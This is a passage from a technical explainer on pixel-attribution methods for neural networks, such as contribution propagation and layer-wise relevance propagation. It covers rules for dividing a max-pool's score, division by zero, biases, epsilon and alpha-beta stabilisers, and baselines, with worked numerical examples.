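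The other drawback is that a child whose activation is just below the maximum receives no contribution. In the linear/max network, each C2 node pools over the whole image. If an image contained two almost identical ∨ shapes, the better match would receive the entire contribution of the ∨ feature, and the other shape would receive none. In his experiment on drawn shapes, Landecker noticed that the maps were also patchy within a single shape. He explained that some S1 nodes contribute nothing because a neighbour has a higher activation, and that the overlapping blocks give some C1 nodes nine parents of the same type and others only four.

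A pixel's contribution is a fair account of what passed through the winning children, but it cannot include the pixel's part in deciding which children won, because the method takes the winners as given. In *Respect the Model*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) measured how much information the pool winners and the on/off states of the ReLUs carry by themselves. They recorded both while running image classifiers on the ImageNet validation photographs, then imposed them on the same networks with an empty image as input. VGG-16 still named the right class for 57.5 per cent of the photographs, compared with 69.8 per cent normally. For ResNet-50, a deeper network, the figures were 56.9 and 74.4 per cent.

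### Other ways to divide a maximum

Suppose a pool holds the values 5 and 4.9 and contributes 5 to the score. Several rules would give the second child nearly half:

- **Equal split.** Every child gets the same amount.
- **Proportional.** A child's share is its value divided by the sum of all the values in the pool.
- **Soft maximum.** A child's share is proportional to e raised to the power of βW, where W is its value and β sets how strongly the rule favours the winner.
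- **Shapley value.** This comes from game theory. Start with every child at zero, switch the children to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the maximum. A child's amount is its average change over all possible orders.

The Shapley value averages what each child adds over both possible orders. If the first child is added first, it adds 5 and the second adds nothing. If the second is added first, it adds 4.9 and the first adds the remaining 0.1. The averages are 2.55 for the first child and 2.45 for the second.

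The table also gives the result for a pool with inputs 3 and −1 and a contribution of 3, and for the inputs of the running example. The soft maximum uses β = 1.

| Rule | Pool of 5 and 4.9 | Pool of 3 and −1 | Inputs of the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | (6, 2, −3) |
| Equal split | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, −4.75, 6.75) |
| Proportional | (2.53, 2.47) | (4.5, −1.5) | (4, 10, −9) |
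| Soft maximum | (2.62, 2.38) | (2.95, 0.05) | (5.83, 1.77, −2.61) |
| Shapley value | (2.55, 2.45) | (3, 0) | (6, 2, −3) |

All five conserve the total, apart from rounding. On the first pool, the four alternatives hardly differ. Negative values separate them.

Equal split does badly in the running example because it gives b half of p's contribution, although b is negative and had no effect on the score. It also breaks the cancellation that protects linear networks when a node's value is close to zero. For example, if x₃ were 2.01, b's value would be −0.01, but b would still receive 3 and would pass −600 to x₂ and 603 to x₃.

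The proportional rule avoids this problem because a child's contribution shrinks along with its value. It is the correct rule for an average pool, which is a linear node with equal weights. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives proportional sharing for this case. Using the rule on a max node treats the node as if it had averaged its children and then rescaled the result.

The proportional rule's weakness is that it divides by the sum of the values in the pool. For values of 3 and −3, the sum is zero and the shares are undefined. For 3 and −2.9, the shares are 30 and −29. For −1 and −2, the smaller value, −2, gets two thirds. Winner-take-all avoids division by zero because it has no denominator. When the children are ReLUs, though, the sum is zero only if every child is zero, and then the pool has no contribution to distribute.

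The soft maximum comes from *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019), which calls the rule "max-take-most" and derives it for nodes that compute a smooth maximum or minimum. For these nodes, the rule follows the network's own computation. The shares are always positive, and the denominator can't be zero. An ordinary max node has no β, so the person making the map would have to choose one, and with a large enough β the rule effectively becomes winner-take-all. The rule also gives a share to children with a value of zero, which causes the same problem as equal split on a smaller scale.

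The Shapley value is the most attractive of the four for a single pool. When the values are positive, it is easy to calculate even for large pools. All the children share the smallest value equally, those above it share the increase to the next value, and so on, until the winner alone receives its lead over the runner-up. A negative child gets nothing if any other child is positive. The amounts also change smoothly when the winner changes. Contributions further down can still jump, because a loser that rises above zero starts to pass on terms that were already large, as a ReLU does when it switches on.

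But all the alternatives fail a version of the collapse test, except the soft maximum when it is applied to soft-maximum nodes. A network gets the same maximum of three numbers whether it uses one pool, as in max(5, 4.9, 4), or two, as in max(max(5, 4.9), 4).

| Rule | One pool of 5, 4.9 and 4 | Two pools |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Equal split | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) | (1.25, 1.25, 2.5) |
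| Proportional | (1.80, 1.76, 1.44) | (1.40, 1.37, 2.22) |
| Shapley value | (1.88, 1.78, 1.33) | (1.53, 1.47, 2) |

With two pools, each of the last three rules ranks the smallest number as the most important. Winner-take-all gives the same answer both times because it equals input times gradient and the function hasn't changed.

A network can also compute a maximum without max-pooling. Montavon and colleagues use ReLUs to write the maximum of two non-negative numbers as half the sum of max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂). For x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4.9, these terms are 0.1, 0 and 9.9. Contribution propagation gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 2.5 and −2.45 through the first term and 2.5 and 2.45 through the third, for a total of (5, 0). The z⁺ rule ignores the negative part of the first term and gives (2.55, 2.45), exactly the Shapley values. A backward rule can therefore produce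 the smoother division, but only in a network that computes the maximum this way.

The disagreement is partly about what a contribution should mean. The network passed on the 5, and the 4.9 could have been any smaller number without affecting the score, so (5, 0) suits anyone who wants to follow the computation, as Landecker did. But removing the winner would lower the maximum by only 0.1, so (5, 0) is a poor guide to how much the network depended on that child.

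### Which rule researchers use

Bach and colleagues also chose winner-take-all when they introduced LRP. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) uses it for networks that classify text, and compares it to how gradients pass back through a max-pooling layer during training. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses it throughout its experiments, and so do Gibaru and Nyiri.

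Montavon and colleagues recommend the proportional rule because they want explanations to be continuous, meaning that nearly equivalent data points should have nearly equivalent explanations. They measure continuity by the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, and this ratio has no upper limit where the winner changes. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) makes a similar case. It proposes a modified gradient that discards values below a threshold. This leaves the maps rough, so it uses proportional sharing at the pools to smooth them.

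Smoothness is easier to demonstrate than correctness, and the experiments provide little evidence about the pooling rule itself. Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten digit across the field of view of a convolutional network and tracked the relevance in four quadrants of the image. Relevance varied sharply with input times gradient but was reasonably continuous with their preferred version of LRP. The methods also divide contributions differently at the ordinary layers, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the pooling layers. Gibaru and Nyiri compared how well six rules find the important pixels on VGG-16, but they used winner-take-all at every pooling layer.

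Montavon and colleagues also suggest avoiding the choice altogether by designing the network with sum or average pooling, for which the proportional rule is exact. For an existing network, they describe cleaning up noisy maps by shifting the image a few pixels in various directions, explaining each version, shifting the maps back and averaging them. They offer this as a remedy for artefacts of the first layer, but it should also soften the effect of changes in which child wins. Each map can use winner-take-all, and children that win in different versions all appear in the average. The averaged contributions add up to the average score of the shifted images, which may differ slightly from the score of the original.

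## Division by zero in networks without biases

The share formula f(U)/V divides by the parent's value, so it fails when a parent is zero. A parent can be zero even if none of its children is, because positive and negative terms can cancel. In the running example this happens at the input (2, 1, 2), where node a is still 3 but c = x₃ − x₁ = 2 − 2 = 0. The score is y = 2·3 − 0 = 6, so c contributes nothing to it. The shares of x₃ and x₁ in c would be 2/0 and −2/0, which are undefined.

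Exact cancellation is common in images. A simple edge detector subtracts the brightness on one side of a line from the brightness on the other, so it outputs zero on a patch of uniform sky, however bright the sky is.

Landecker raised the problem right after defining the algorithm and called it a shortcoming of the method in its most general form. He dealt with it separately for the two kinds of network in his experiments. In HMAX, the denominators at the pattern detectors are sums of exponentials, so they are always positive. In the linear/max network, the denominators can be zero, but he found that they cancel out of the final result.

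The contributions close to the problem input suggest why. The table follows the two amounts that c passes down as x₃ goes through 2.

| x₃ | Value of c | Contribution of c | Share of x₃ in c | Passed to x₃ | Passed to x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 201 | −2.01 | 2 |
| 2.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 20,001 | −2.0001 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −199 | −1.99 | 2 |

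The share grows without limit near the gap and changes sign across it, but the amounts passed down approach the same values, −2 and 2, on both sides. Such a gap is called a removable singularity, a point where the formula has no value but exactly one value would make it continuous.

### Landecker's collapsed formula

Collapsing the linear/max network into a weighted sum of pixels also avoids the gap, because it never requires computing a share. Landecker does this in Appendix B of the dissertation, "Obviating Division-by-Zero with Linear/Max Networks". In the derivation, i stands for a C2 node, j for an S2 node, k for a C1 node, l for an S1 node and h for a pixel. The coefficients β are the weights of the linear nodes, and the δs mark the winners at the max nodes. The derivation has four steps.

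1. Substitute each layer into the one above, which turns the whole network into one nested formula:

   Y = Σᵢ βᵢ Σⱼ δᵢⱼ Σₖ βⱼₖ Σₗ δₖₗ Σₕ βₗₕxₕ

   Each sum runs only over the children of the node before it.

2. Move all the coefficients into the innermost sum. Then let every sum run over its entire layer, with a coefficient of zero wherever two nodes have no connection.

3. The range of each sum no longer depends on the others, so change their order and put the pixels first:

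   Y = Σₕ γₕxₕ, where γₕ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Σₗ βᵢδᵢⱼβⱼₖδₖₗβₗₕ

4. Apply Theorem 3 to this linear formula, which gives pixel h the contribution γₕxₕ.

The running example, with its two max nodes, has fewer layers but works the same way. At (2, 1, 2), the first pool contains a = 3 and b = 0, and the second contains c = 0 and d = −1. The pools select a and c, so the collapsed score is again 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, and the contributions are 6, 2 and −2. The zero causes no problem because the collapsed formula uses the expression x₃ − x₁ rather than the value of c.

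Step 4 goes slightly further than Theorem 3 allows. The theorem is that the layer-by-layer algorithm and the collapsed formula agree, but its proof divides by the value of every hidden node, and at (2, 1, 2) the algorithm is undefined. The appendix in effect uses the collapsed formula to define contributions in such cases. This is sensible because the formula matches the algorithm at neighbouring inputs and gives the values missing from the table.

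Landecker used the collapsed formula to calculate the pixel maps for his experiment on drawn shapes. Except at ties, these maps are therefore input-times-gradient maps, although Appendix B does not mention derivatives.

### Cancelling the denominator at each layer

The same cancellation works one layer at a time, without collapsing the network. Write each node's contribution as its value times another number, its multiplier M:

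C(V) = V · M(V)

If V is a linear node and its child U has the weight w, the amount that V passes to U is

(wU/V) · V · M(V) = wU · M(V)

The value V cancels before anyone has to divide by it. A max node needs no division in the first place, because its shares are the δs. It passes δ · V · M(V) to U, and since δ is nonzero only when U equals V, this is the same as δU · M(V). In both cases the amount is U times something that doesn't depend on U's own value once the winners are fixed. Adding up the amounts from all of U's parents and taking out the factor U leaves a rule for the multipliers alone:

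- M(Y) = 1
- M(U) = the sum of w · M(V) over U's linear parents, plus the sum of δ · M(V) over its max parents
- C(U) = U · M(U)

The last line is a single multiplication. At (2, 1, 2), the linear version of the running example gives the following results.

| Node | Value | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| c | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3 | 6 |
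| x₂ | 1 | 2·1 = 2 | 2 |
| x₃ | 2 | (−1)·1 = −1 | −2 |

As the row for c shows, the original algorithm cannot continue past c because it passes down only contributions, and c's contribution is 0 whatever its multiplier is. Calculating the amounts for x₁ and x₃ requires c's multiplier of −1, which means that raising c would lower the score.

This form also repairs the proof of conservation. Landecker's proof relies on Lemma 1, that the shares in a node add up to 1, which is meaningless when the shares are undefined. In this form, a linear node passes down the amounts wU · M(V). The terms wU add up to V, so the amounts add up to V · M(V) = C(V), even when V is zero. For example, node c passes down 2 and −2, which add up to its contribution of 0.

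The score y can also be zero, and it is the first number the algorithm divides by. At the input (1, 1, 5), the linear network has a = 2, c = 4 and y = 0. This input lies on the boundary between the two classes, so someone may well want it explained, but both shares in y are undefined. With multipliers, the calculation starts from M(y) = 1 and gives the inputs contributions of 3, 2 and −5, which means the evidence on the two sides is equal.

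Appendix B and the multipliers lead to the same numbers because they organise the same sum differently. The formula for γₕ in the appendix has one term for every combination of an S1, a C1, an S2 and a C2 node. Taking out common factors turns it into

γₕ = Σₗ βₗₕ (Σₖ δₖₗ (Σⱼ βⱼₖ (Σᵢ δᵢⱼβᵢ)))

The innermost bracket is the multiplier of S2 node j. The next brackets are the multipliers of C1 node k and S1 node l, and the whole expression is the multiplier of pixel h. Working outwards from the innermost bracket therefore visits each connection once and also gives the contribution of every hidden node, whereas the appendix gives a formula only for the pixels.

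### Equivalence with input times gradient

The rule for the multipliers is the same as backpropagation, the usual way of computing derivatives for training. Backpropagation starts with 1 at the output and multiplies by the weights as it moves back through the layers, and at a max node it passes the derivative only to the largest input. M(U) is therefore the derivative of the score with respect to U, so C(U) is again input times gradient. Standard software computes the gradient in one backward pass.

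Researchers have since derived the result for LRP several times. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves it for networks with piecewise linear activations, if the calculation includes the biases. LRP normally adds a stabiliser to its denominators, so the proof shows that the relevance approaches input times gradient as the stabiliser shrinks to zero. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same substitution explicitly. It divides the relevance at each layer by the layer's input, passes the quotient down, and multiplies by the pixel values only at the input layer. It does this to compare stabilised LRP with the gradient and explain why one is better to optimise during training.

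In *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, a series of posts on visualising networks, Hobson (2022) also divides relevance by value and finds that this turns LRP's normalised rule for weighted sums into the ordinary gradient rule. His derivation is closer to the multipliers than to Appendix B, since he rewrites one type of layer at a time. He also considers activation functions other than the ReLU, which Landecker's linear/max network does not have.

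The cancelled form has a practical advantage even when no node is exactly zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that input times gradient contains no fraction, so it needs no stabiliser. Code that computes the shares explicitly needs a stabiliser whose size is somewhat arbitrary.

The equivalence depends on the kinds of node in the network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that when a weighted sum U goes through an arbitrary activation function f, LRP follows a modified chain rule in which the ratio f(U)/U replaces the derivative f′(U). Contribution propagation uses the same shares, so its multipliers follow the same rule. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the derivative are 1 when U is positive and 0 when U is negative.

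For a curved function, the ratio of output to input can differ greatly from the derivative. Suppose the score is tanh(x₁ + x₂), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At (3, −1), the sum is 2 and the score is about 0.964. The ratio is 0.482, so contribution propagation assigns the inputs contributions of 1.446 and −0.482, which add up to the score. The derivative is only 0.071 because the curve is nearly flat there, so input times gradient assigns 0.212 and −0.071, which add up to 0.141.

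### Why the missing share is not zero

A programmer who meets 2/0 might set the share to zero, reasoning that c contributes nothing and so has nothing to divide. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ would then receive contributions only from a.

| Treatment of c at (2, 1, 2) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled form | 6 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Undefined shares set to zero | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

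Checking conservation can't detect the mistake, because the amounts that go missing at a zero-valued node always add up to zero and leave the total unchanged.

Other checks do reveal it. In the linear network, changing x₃ from 2 to 0 raises the score from 6 to 8, so x₃ was lowering the score by 2, but the second row gives it no contribution. The second row also fails the collapse test. In the equivalent network, the hidden nodes p = 3x₁ − x₃ and q = x₂ equal 4 and 1 at (2, 1, 2), so no share is undefined and the contributions are 6, 2 and −2. Setting undefined shares to zero would therefore give two different explanations for the same function and input.

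The best argument for the zero share is that it makes cleaner pictures, but it does so only where the cancellation is exact. On the patch of uniform sky, an edge detector with a nonzero multiplier gives large positive contributions to the pixels on one side and large negative ones to those on the other, although it detected nothing. Many people would prefer a blank patch, and the zero share produces one. But if one pixel differs by a thousandth, the shares become defined and the large contributions return. A rule that suppressed them consistently would also have to reduce the contributions passed down by nodes close to zero, which would change the explanation for ordinary data.

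A uniform patch can also make linear nodes in a max pool tie at zero, and the contributions then depend on which node is chosen as the winner. Suppose the score is max(x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃) and all three inputs are 1, so both children are zero. If the first child receives the pooling node's multiplier, the inputs contribute 1, −1 and 0. If the second receives it, they contribute 0, 1 and −1. Landecker's 1/r rule averages the two and gives ½, 0 and −½. All three results add up to the score of zero. The choice matters because a linear node with the value zero, unlike an inactive ReLU, can still pass down nonzero amounts that cancel. Landecker's drawn shapes had a background of random noise, which makes exact ties of this kind unlikely.

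### When a node passes through zero

Gibaru and Nyiri build the zero share into their definitions. Relevance flows only through an "active graph", which contains the nodes and connections that carry a nonzero amount on the forward pass. A node with the value zero drops out with all its connections. For the running example, this produces (4, 2, 0). They note that the score's derivative at such a node may still be nonzero, but argue that no relevance belongs to the node. That is true of c, whose contribution is 0 under either treatment, but c's children lose contribution under the zero share.

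This is why their theorem on input times gradient excludes hidden linear nodes with the value zero. They call the condition sharp, meaning that the theorem would fail without it, and the running example confirms this, since input times gradient is (6, 2, −2) there. The condition doesn't affect their results for VGG-16, because all of that network's hidden nodes are ReLU or max nodes.

The cancelled form also gives the size of the jump in contributions when a ReLU switches on. Gibaru and Nyiri show that as the weighted sum falls to zero from above, the amount passed to each child approaches wU · M(V), as it does for a linear node. Below zero, the ReLU passes nothing down, so no value assigned at zero can make the contributions continuous.

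They illustrate this with a small network whose inputs are −2 and 1, together with a constant input of 1 for the biases. One of its ReLUs receives −2 from the first input and 2 from the second, so its total input is exactly zero, and the network's score is 6. With this ReLU off, the first input, the second input and the constant contribute 2, 2 and 2. As soon as it switches on, they contribute 0, 4 and 2. The score hardly changes, but the first input's entire contribution shifts to the second input.

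At the switching point, the slope of the ReLU can be taken as either 0 or 1. The derivative of the score with respect to the first input is then −1 or 0, respectively, and a program that computes gradients must use one of these values. The active graph corresponds to a slope of 0. Dropping a zero-valued node is therefore a legitimate convention for a ReLU, because it agrees with the contributions on one side of the switching point, but for a linear node it agrees with neither side.

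### Zeros that do not cancel

The cancellation works because a linear or max node's contribution is proportional to its value, so the contribution is zero whenever the value is. Landecker's definition of an additive network also allows functions for which this is false. One example is the score cos(U), where U = x₁ − x₂. When both inputs are 1, U = 0 and the score is cos(0) = 1. The algorithm gives U the whole score, so U has a contribution of 1 but a value of 0. It must then divide that contribution between the terms 1 and −1 in proportion to their shares of U, which requires dividing by zero. Writing C(U) = U · M(U) does not avoid this, because no finite M(U) satisfies 1 = 0 · M(U).

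We can't infer an answer from nearby inputs either. The next table shows the contributions of x₁ and x₂ on both sides of the zero for several functions used in place of the cosine, with x₂ fixed at 1.

| Score | x₁ = 0.99 | x₁ = 1.01 | What happens at x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2U | (1.98, −2) | (2.02, −2) | Approaches (2, −2) |
| sin(U) | (0.99, −1.00) | (1.01, −1.00) | Approaches (1, −1) |
| max(U, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.01, −1) | Jumps |
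| Cube root of U | (21.3, −21.5) | (21.8, −21.5) | Grows without limit |
| cos(U) | (−99.0, 100.0) | (101.0, −100.0) | Grows without limit and changes sign |

Which case applies depends on how the ratio f(U)/U behaves near zero. If f(0) = 0 and f has a derivative at zero, the ratio approaches that derivative, and the gap is removable. The ReLU has f(0) = 0 but different slopes on the two sides, so the ratio jumps. The cube root is also zero at zero, but it is infinitely steep there, so the ratio grows without bound. Hobson gives much the same conditions for his version of the ratio, requiring that the function be zero at zero and not have a cusp there like that of a square root.

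For the cosine, f(0) is not zero, so the singularity cannot be removed. The cosine is rare in classifiers, but the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵁ), a standard activation function, has the same problem because it equals ½ at zero. When the inputs to such a unit almost cancel, the unit assigns them very large contributions of opposite sign. These contributions still add up correctly, so checking conservation again does not reveal the problem.

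The right division is hard to say because the inputs had little to do with the result. The score cos(x₁ − x₂) is already 1 when both inputs are zero. Hobson solves this by treating an activation function with f(0) ≠ 0 as if it had a bias. The cosine becomes 1 + (cos(U) − 1), and the constant 1 belongs to no input. The remaining part, cos(U) − 1, is zero and flat at U = 0, so the ratio (cos(U) − 1)/U approaches zero there. Both inputs then contribute nothing at (1, 1), and the whole score goes to the bias.

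## Biases, small denominators and stabilised rules

Landecker's networks had no biases, but most trained networks have them. Each linear node adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum before a ReLU sets any negative total to zero, so the bias determines how large the weighted sum must be for the node to have a positive output.

Since a bias belongs to no input, it is tempting to leave it out when dividing up a node's contribution. Suppose node c in the linear example has a bias of 1:

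a = x₁ + x₂

c = x₃ − x₁ + 1

y = 2a − c

At the input (2, 1, 2.001), a = 3, c = 1.001 and y = 4.999, so c contributes −1.001 to the score. Its children supply 2.001 and −2, which sum to only 0.001. If the children's shares must sum to 1, they are 2.001/0.001 = 2,001 and −2/0.001 = −2,000. Node c then passes about −2,003 to x₃ and 2,002 to x₁. With the amounts from a included, x₁, x₂ and x₃ contribute about 2,006, 2 and −2,003. The unrounded contributions sum to exactly 4.999, so they pass a conservation check.

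Without biases, a small denominator does no harm, because the node's contribution is small by the same factor and the two cancel. Here the denominator is 0.001 but the contribution is −1.001, because the bias supplies nearly all of c's value. The results can also have the wrong signs. If x₃ were 1.5, c would be 0.5 but its children would supply −0.5. Dividing by −0.5 would assign 1.5 to x₃ and −2 to x₁, even though x₃ lowers the score through c and x₁ raises it.

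The remedy is to count the bias as one more child, with a constant value of 1. The denominator is then c's full value, 1.001, which cancels as before. Node c passes −2.001 to x₃, 2 to x₁ and −1 to the bias. In total, the inputs contribute 6, 2 and −2.001, which match their terms in the collapsed score, 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 1. The multiplier form from the previous section gives the same amounts because adding a constant doesn't change a derivative. The inputs' contributions now add up to 5.999, so anyone comparing a pixel map's total with the score has to add the biases' −1.

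### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues designed LRP for classifiers that were already trained, so they could not choose to omit biases. One of their test cases was a pre-trained 15-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

Two constraints define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The amounts that a node passes down must add up to its contribution, and a node's contribution must be the sum of the amounts it receives. Any rule that meets both counts as LRP. Contribution propagation meets both in a network without biases, so in hindsight it is an early form of LRP, published two years before LRP was named. In *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017), Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the two methods in almost the same words, as applying a conserving rule at each unit of the network. They add that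 the choice of rules in LRP was mainly heuristic.

For a network with biases, Bach and colleagues put the node's full value V, including its bias b, in the denominator. The children's shares then add up to 1 − b/V, and the remaining b/V goes to the bias. If b and V have opposite signs, the children receive more in total than the node had. This relaxes the first constraint, which holds exactly only if the bias counts as a child.

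Bach and colleagues suggest that one can redistribute the bias's part over the children if necessary, and they divide it equally in an example with a linear classifier. In the network above, dividing c's −1 equally between x₁ and x₃ gives contributions of 5.5, 2 and −2.501, which add up to the score of 4.999. In the collapsed score, dividing the same bias equally among all three inputs gives 5.67, 1.67 and −2.33 instead. Leaving the bias as a separate item avoids this dependence on the network's layout.

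### The epsilon rule

Even with the bias in the denominator, the shares are undefined at V = 0 and very large nearby. Bach and colleagues therefore add a stabiliser ε, which moves the denominator away from zero:

- share of U in V = f(U)/(V + ε) if V is zero or more
- share of U in V = f(U)/(V − ε) if V is negative

The denominator is now never smaller than ε in size. The shares in a node add up to |V|/(|V| + ε) instead of 1, if we count the bias as a child, so at each node the rule loses

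C(V) · ε/(|V| + ε)

This loss is tiny when V is near zero, because C(V) is tiny, but the effect on the individual children can be large. To see this, we can apply the rule at c with ε = 0.01 in the linear example without the bias. At (2, 1, 2.001), c = 0.001 and the score is 5.999.

| Rule at c | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shares | 6 | 2 | −2.001 | 5.999 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.01 | 4.18 | 2 | −0.18 | 5.9999 |

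The total is off by less than 0.001, but x₃ has lost 91 per cent of its contribution and x₁ has lost 30 per cent. The missing amounts, about 1.82 and −1.82, cancel in the sum.

In multiplier form, child U receives wU · M(V) without a stabiliser. The epsilon rule multiplies this amount by |V|/(|V| + ε), which is one half when |V| equals ε and one eleventh in the example. The rule therefore sharply reduces contributions passed through a weakly active node. At V = 0 no child receives anything, which is the zero share from the previous section, and as |V| grows the result approaches that of the plain rule. Besides preventing a crash, the stabiliser makes the map smoother by changing the contributions.

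Many users want this effect. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, describe the epsilon rule as a way to reduce noise by absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. But whether a node counts as weak depends on its size relative to ε, and the scale of a hidden node is arbitrary. We could replace c with c′ = 100(x₃ − x₁) and compute the score as 2a − c′/100 without changing the function. At the same input c′ is 0.1, and the rule with ε = 0.01 now gives 5.82, 2 and −1.82. With the same ε, the rule removes about nine tenths of x₃'s contribution in the original network but only about one tenth in the rescaled one.

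A stabiliser also can't make up for a missing bias. In the biased network, where c = 1.001, the outcome depends mostly on whether the denominator includes the bias.

| Denominator at c | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children only | 2,006 | 2 | −2,003 | – |
| Children only, with ε = 0.01 | 186 | 2 | −182 | – |
| Children and bias | 6 | 2 | −2.001 | −1 |
| Children and bias, with ε = 0.01 | 5.98 | 2 | −1.98 | −0.99 |

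The stabiliser hardly matters here when the bias is included. Without the bias, ε = 0.01 reduces the error in x₃'s contribution from about 2,001 to 180, and only a much larger ε would hide the error.

Later papers, such as Nyiri and Gibaru's, often write the epsilon rule with V + ε in the denominator, whatever the sign of V. Taken literally, that version only moves the division by zero from V = 0 to V = −ε. Bach and colleagues' version prevents this by giving ε the same sign as V.

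### Separating positive and negative terms

Bach and colleagues offer a second rule that needs no stabiliser. It divides the positive terms in a node by the sum of the positive terms, and the negative terms by the sum of the negative terms:

share of U in V = α · f(U)⁺/(sum of all f⁺) + β · f(U)⁻/(sum of all f⁻)

Here f(U)⁺ is the term if it is positive and zero otherwise, f(U)⁻ is the term if it is negative and zero otherwise, and α + β = 1. If a node has a bias, the bias is added to the sum that matches its sign. Some later papers put a minus sign in front of β, so what Bach and colleagues would write as α = 2, β = −1 becomes α = 2, β = 1.

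Numbers with the same sign can't cancel, so each sum is at least as large in magnitude as any term in it, and both fractions lie between 0 and 1. At (2, 1, 2.001) in the network without a bias, the plain shares of x₃ and x₁ in c are 2,001 and −2,000. With α = 2 and β = −1, they are 2 and −1.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which uses only the positive terms. The next table applies several settings to the linear example at (2, 1, 3), first layer by layer and then to the collapsed score 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃. Node a has no negative terms, so its second fraction is 0/0. The table uses plain shares for a, because α = 2 would otherwise double its contribution.

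| Rule | Two-layer network | Collapsed network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shares | (6, 2, −3) | (6, 2, −3) |
| α = 1, β = 0 | (3.33, 1.67, 0) | (3.75, 1.25, 0) |
| α = 2, β = −1 | (11.67, 3.33, −10) | (7.5, 2.5, −5) |
| α = ½, β = ½ | (2.92, 0.83, 1.25) | (1.88, 0.63, 2.5) |

Every row adds up to 5, apart from rounding, but only the plain shares stay the same when the network is collapsed. The other rules separate positive and negative terms at each node, before the signs along a whole route combine. The positive-only rule stops at c because c's term in the score is negative, so x₁ never receives the 2 from its route through c. Collapsing the network merges x₁'s two routes into a single positive term before the rule is applied, so x₁ gets credit for both.

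Bounded shares don't guarantee sensible contributions either. With α = 2 and β = −1, all the negative relevance in a node goes to its negative terms, however small they are. At (2, 1, 2.001), the terms in the score are 6 and −0.001, so c receives −5.999, although it lowered the score by only 0.001. The inputs receive about 14, 4 and −12. If x₃ falls from 2.001 to 1.999, c's term turns positive and the inputs receive about 4, 2 and 0. The plain rule gives them about 6, 2 and −2 at both values of x₃.

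The positive-only rule has no such jump here, but it can't show evidence against a positive score. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues consider this an advantage. They call a map consistent if it conserves the score and has no negative entries, so a score of zero must have an empty map. The linear example without a bias has a score of zero at (1, 1, 5), where plain shares give 3, 2 and −5 instead of an empty map. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes the model has no contradictory evidence. That assumption suits a score that measures how much of an object is present, but it suits Landecker's classifiers less well because their scores compare one class with another, and evidence against the decision is part of the explanation.

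The γ rule is a compromise that multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ and leaves the negative weights unchanged, so some negative evidence survives. Nyiri and Gibaru describe it as the usual choice for the lower layers of image networks, where people want smooth maps. In the biased network at (2, 1, 2.001), with γ = 0.25 and the bias left out, x₃'s term in c becomes 2.501 and x₁'s stays at −2. The denominator rises from 0.001 to 0.501, and c passes −5.0 to x₃ and 4.0 to x₁. These are about twice the correct amounts, but much closer to them than −2,003 and 2,002.

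Researchers often mix these rules within one network. For VGG-16, Xiong and colleagues divide contributions equally at the input layer, use the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and apply the epsilon rule everywhere else. The resulting map depends partly on these choices, which are not part of the network's computation, so two people can apply LRP to the same prediction and get different maps.

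### Baselines

Another way to deal with a bias is to subtract it. DeepLIFT runs the network on the datum and on a reference input that the user chooses, then divides up the difference between the two scores. At a linear node, the bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so each child's part is its weight times the change in its value.

In the biased network, the reference (0, 0, 0) has a score of −1. The score at (2, 1, 2.001) is 4.999, so the difference is 5.999. The inputs contribute 6, 2 and −2.001 to it, the same amounts we got by counting the bias as a child. The bias's −1 is now the score of the reference.

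The two treatments differ once there is a ReLU. Suppose the score is max(x − 1, 0) and x = 3, so the score is 2. If the bias counts as a child, x contributes 3 and the bias contributes −1, which reflects the threshold x had to exceed. DeepLIFT's basic rule for an activation function scales contributions by the change in output over the change in input. From a reference of x = 0, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3 and x contributes 3 × 2/3 = 2. The whole score goes to x because the score would have been zero without it. Both treatments are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things.

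Plain contribution propagation uses a baseline of zero, so its results depend on the zero point of each input's scale. Suppose x₁ in the linear example is a temperature of 2 °C. It contributes 6 to the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃. If we record the same temperature in kelvins, as 275.15, it contributes 825.45, and the network needs an extra bias of −819.45 to compute the same score.

Stating the baseline makes the contribution independent of the units. Measured from the freezing point, a temperature of 2 °C contributes 3 · 2 = 6 on either scale. But the contribution still depends on the baseline chosen. Compared with a typical day of 10 °C, the same temperature contributes 3 · (2 − 10) = −24. Both values are correct, even though the temperature supports the decision in the first comparison and opposes it in the second.

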